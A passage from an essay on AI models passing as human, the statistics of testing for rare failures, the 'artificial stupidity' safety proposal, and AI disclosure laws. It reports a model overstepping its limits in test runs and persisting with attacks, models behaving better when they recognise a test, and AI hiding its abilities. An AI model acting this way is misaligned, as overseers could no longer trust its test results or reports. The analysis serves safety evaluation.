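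The deceit that a Turing test requires is much less of a problem for oversight, because the company that enters a model in the test knows that the model is a machine. But training a model to make false claims might also make it less honest in other work, as Marks and colleagues' prediction about secret instructions suggests. Its reports to its own developers would then lose their value.

### What erratic behaviour costs in testing

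Testers can respond to unreliable reports by watching what a system does, and here unpredictability becomes expensive. Suppose that a system fails, by whatever definition the testers choose, with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

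(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a hundred takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out one in a thousand takes about 3,000. If one failure occurs, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to rule out the one-in-a-thousand rate.

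The formula shows that a few clean runs in AISI's exercise establish little. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models never overstepped in 44 runs between them, which is good evidence that their combined rate was below about 7 per cent. But if AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had only about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent, so any one of the five could have been as prone to overstepping as Mythos 5.

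Erratic behaviour adds to the work of testing because testers must run many trials of each situation. If a system always responded to a given situation in the same way, one trial would be enough, and testers could spend their time finding new situations. At 3,000 trials each, a hundred situations require 300,000 trials. Mixing the situations together would take fewer trials, but it would measure only the average failure rate and could hide one situation in which the system fails half the time. Moodiness adds to this work only if it affects whether the system keeps to its limits.

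The calculation also holds only if trials resemble real use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass 3,000 trials and still fail regularly in real use, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. This is the problem with the newer models' low attack rates in the GitHub replays. The problem doesn't depend on a human-like temper, since a polite and consistent model could distinguish tests from real use as well as a moody one.

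### Human limits as a safety measure

Some human weaknesses might make AI safer, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would limit such a system's memory and speed to about human levels or below, forbid it to rewrite its own code, and give it some of the biases psychologists have found in people.

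Each bias has a purpose. The planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long things take and what they cost, should make the system bad at planning a takeover. The spotlight effect, which leads people to overestimate how many others are watching them, should make it behave just as well when nobody is watching. Status quo bias should make it reluctant to change the world. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also include courtesy bias, so that the system avoids giving offence. Their safe machine would have human weaknesses but be more polite than most people, nearly the opposite of the character that the argument from human vice calls for.

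The AISI incident was an unplanned test of two of these ideas, and the results are discouraging. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to give AI systems confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that supports existing beliefs, so that they keep reinforcing their belief that helping people is right. Mythos 5 reasoned in a similarly one-sided way, but it convinced itself that its targets weren't real. Such a bias reinforces whatever a system is already inclined to do, good or bad.

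The spotlight effect has the same weakness. A system that thinks somebody is always watching may behave well to satisfy the watcher. It may also infer that it is in a test where nothing is real, so an attack will hurt nobody. AISI found evidence of the first reaction in the newer models and of the second in Mythos 5.

The planning fallacy could also make an AI system more dangerous. A system that plans poorly is less likely to succeed at something dangerous, but it may be more likely to try because it underestimates the difficulties, and failed attempts can still do damage. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 rarely gave up an attack once it was under way, stopping on its own in only 2 per cent of replays from the middle or late stages. Anthropic suggests that the attack gathered "momentum". People also find it hard to abandon a bad project after putting a lot of effort into it, and this would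 be a bad trait to copy in AI.

Limits on hardware don't depend on such guesses about character. Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider more than about 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, since a system with that much could carry a copy of Wikipedia. This limit would rule out the larger Llama model that did well in Jones and Bergen's games, which has 405 billion parameters and needs about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters fits easily after compression, but models of about that size became malicious after harmful training in Vetter and colleagues' experiments. Limiting storage reduces what a system can do but doesn't make it any better disposed towards people.

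Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge other problems with their proposal. It assumes that the first AGI will be a neural network modelled on the human brain. A system so heavily restricted might not be generally intelligent, and a ban on self-modification could conflict with the need to let people correct it. The method also would not lead to a safe system with more than human ability.

A machine can pass as human without actually having these limits. Trazzi and Yampolskiy mention Google Duplex, a 2018 system that said "uh" while booking an appointment by phone. The hesitation made it sound more human without reducing its abilities. They also note that an AI can use apparent weakness to please people, as when a video game gives enemies poor aim so that the player feels skilful. The limits have to be real to make an AI safer, but a machine can do well on the Turing test by only pretending to have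 them. A machine that hides its abilities well would pass more easily and be harder to assess.

### Rules that remove the reason to pass

If AI systems have to identify themselves, developers have less reason to make them pass as human, with or without unappealing traits. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required such disclosure since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious.

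China's rules specifically for services that imitate people took effect on 15 July 2026. That month, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing such products. Besides disclosure, the December 2025 draft required companion services to provide an easy way to leave and forbade them to obstruct users who wanted to, which would cover most of the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found.

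Peter and colleagues support disclosure but expect that it "will not be enough". They also want systems to be tested for how human-like they are, and companies to be required to publish the resulting ratings, as film distributors do with age ratings. In Kleinert and colleagues' studies, the AI lost its advantage in creating closeness when people knew it was an AI. In the Jessie experiment, people knew this from the start and still stayed longer than they had meant to. Disclosure seems to reduce the extra trust that people give to a supposed human, but not the effect of a well-targeted hook that keeps them talking.

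Disclosure rules also work only on those who obey them. Reddit's forum already had a rule against undisclosed AI, which the Zurich researchers knowingly broke. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's activity violated its terms of service, but the terms had not prevented it. The more reliably companies label their systems, the more readily people may assume that an unlabeled account belongs to a person, which would make the remaining impostors more convincing even if their behavior stayed the same.
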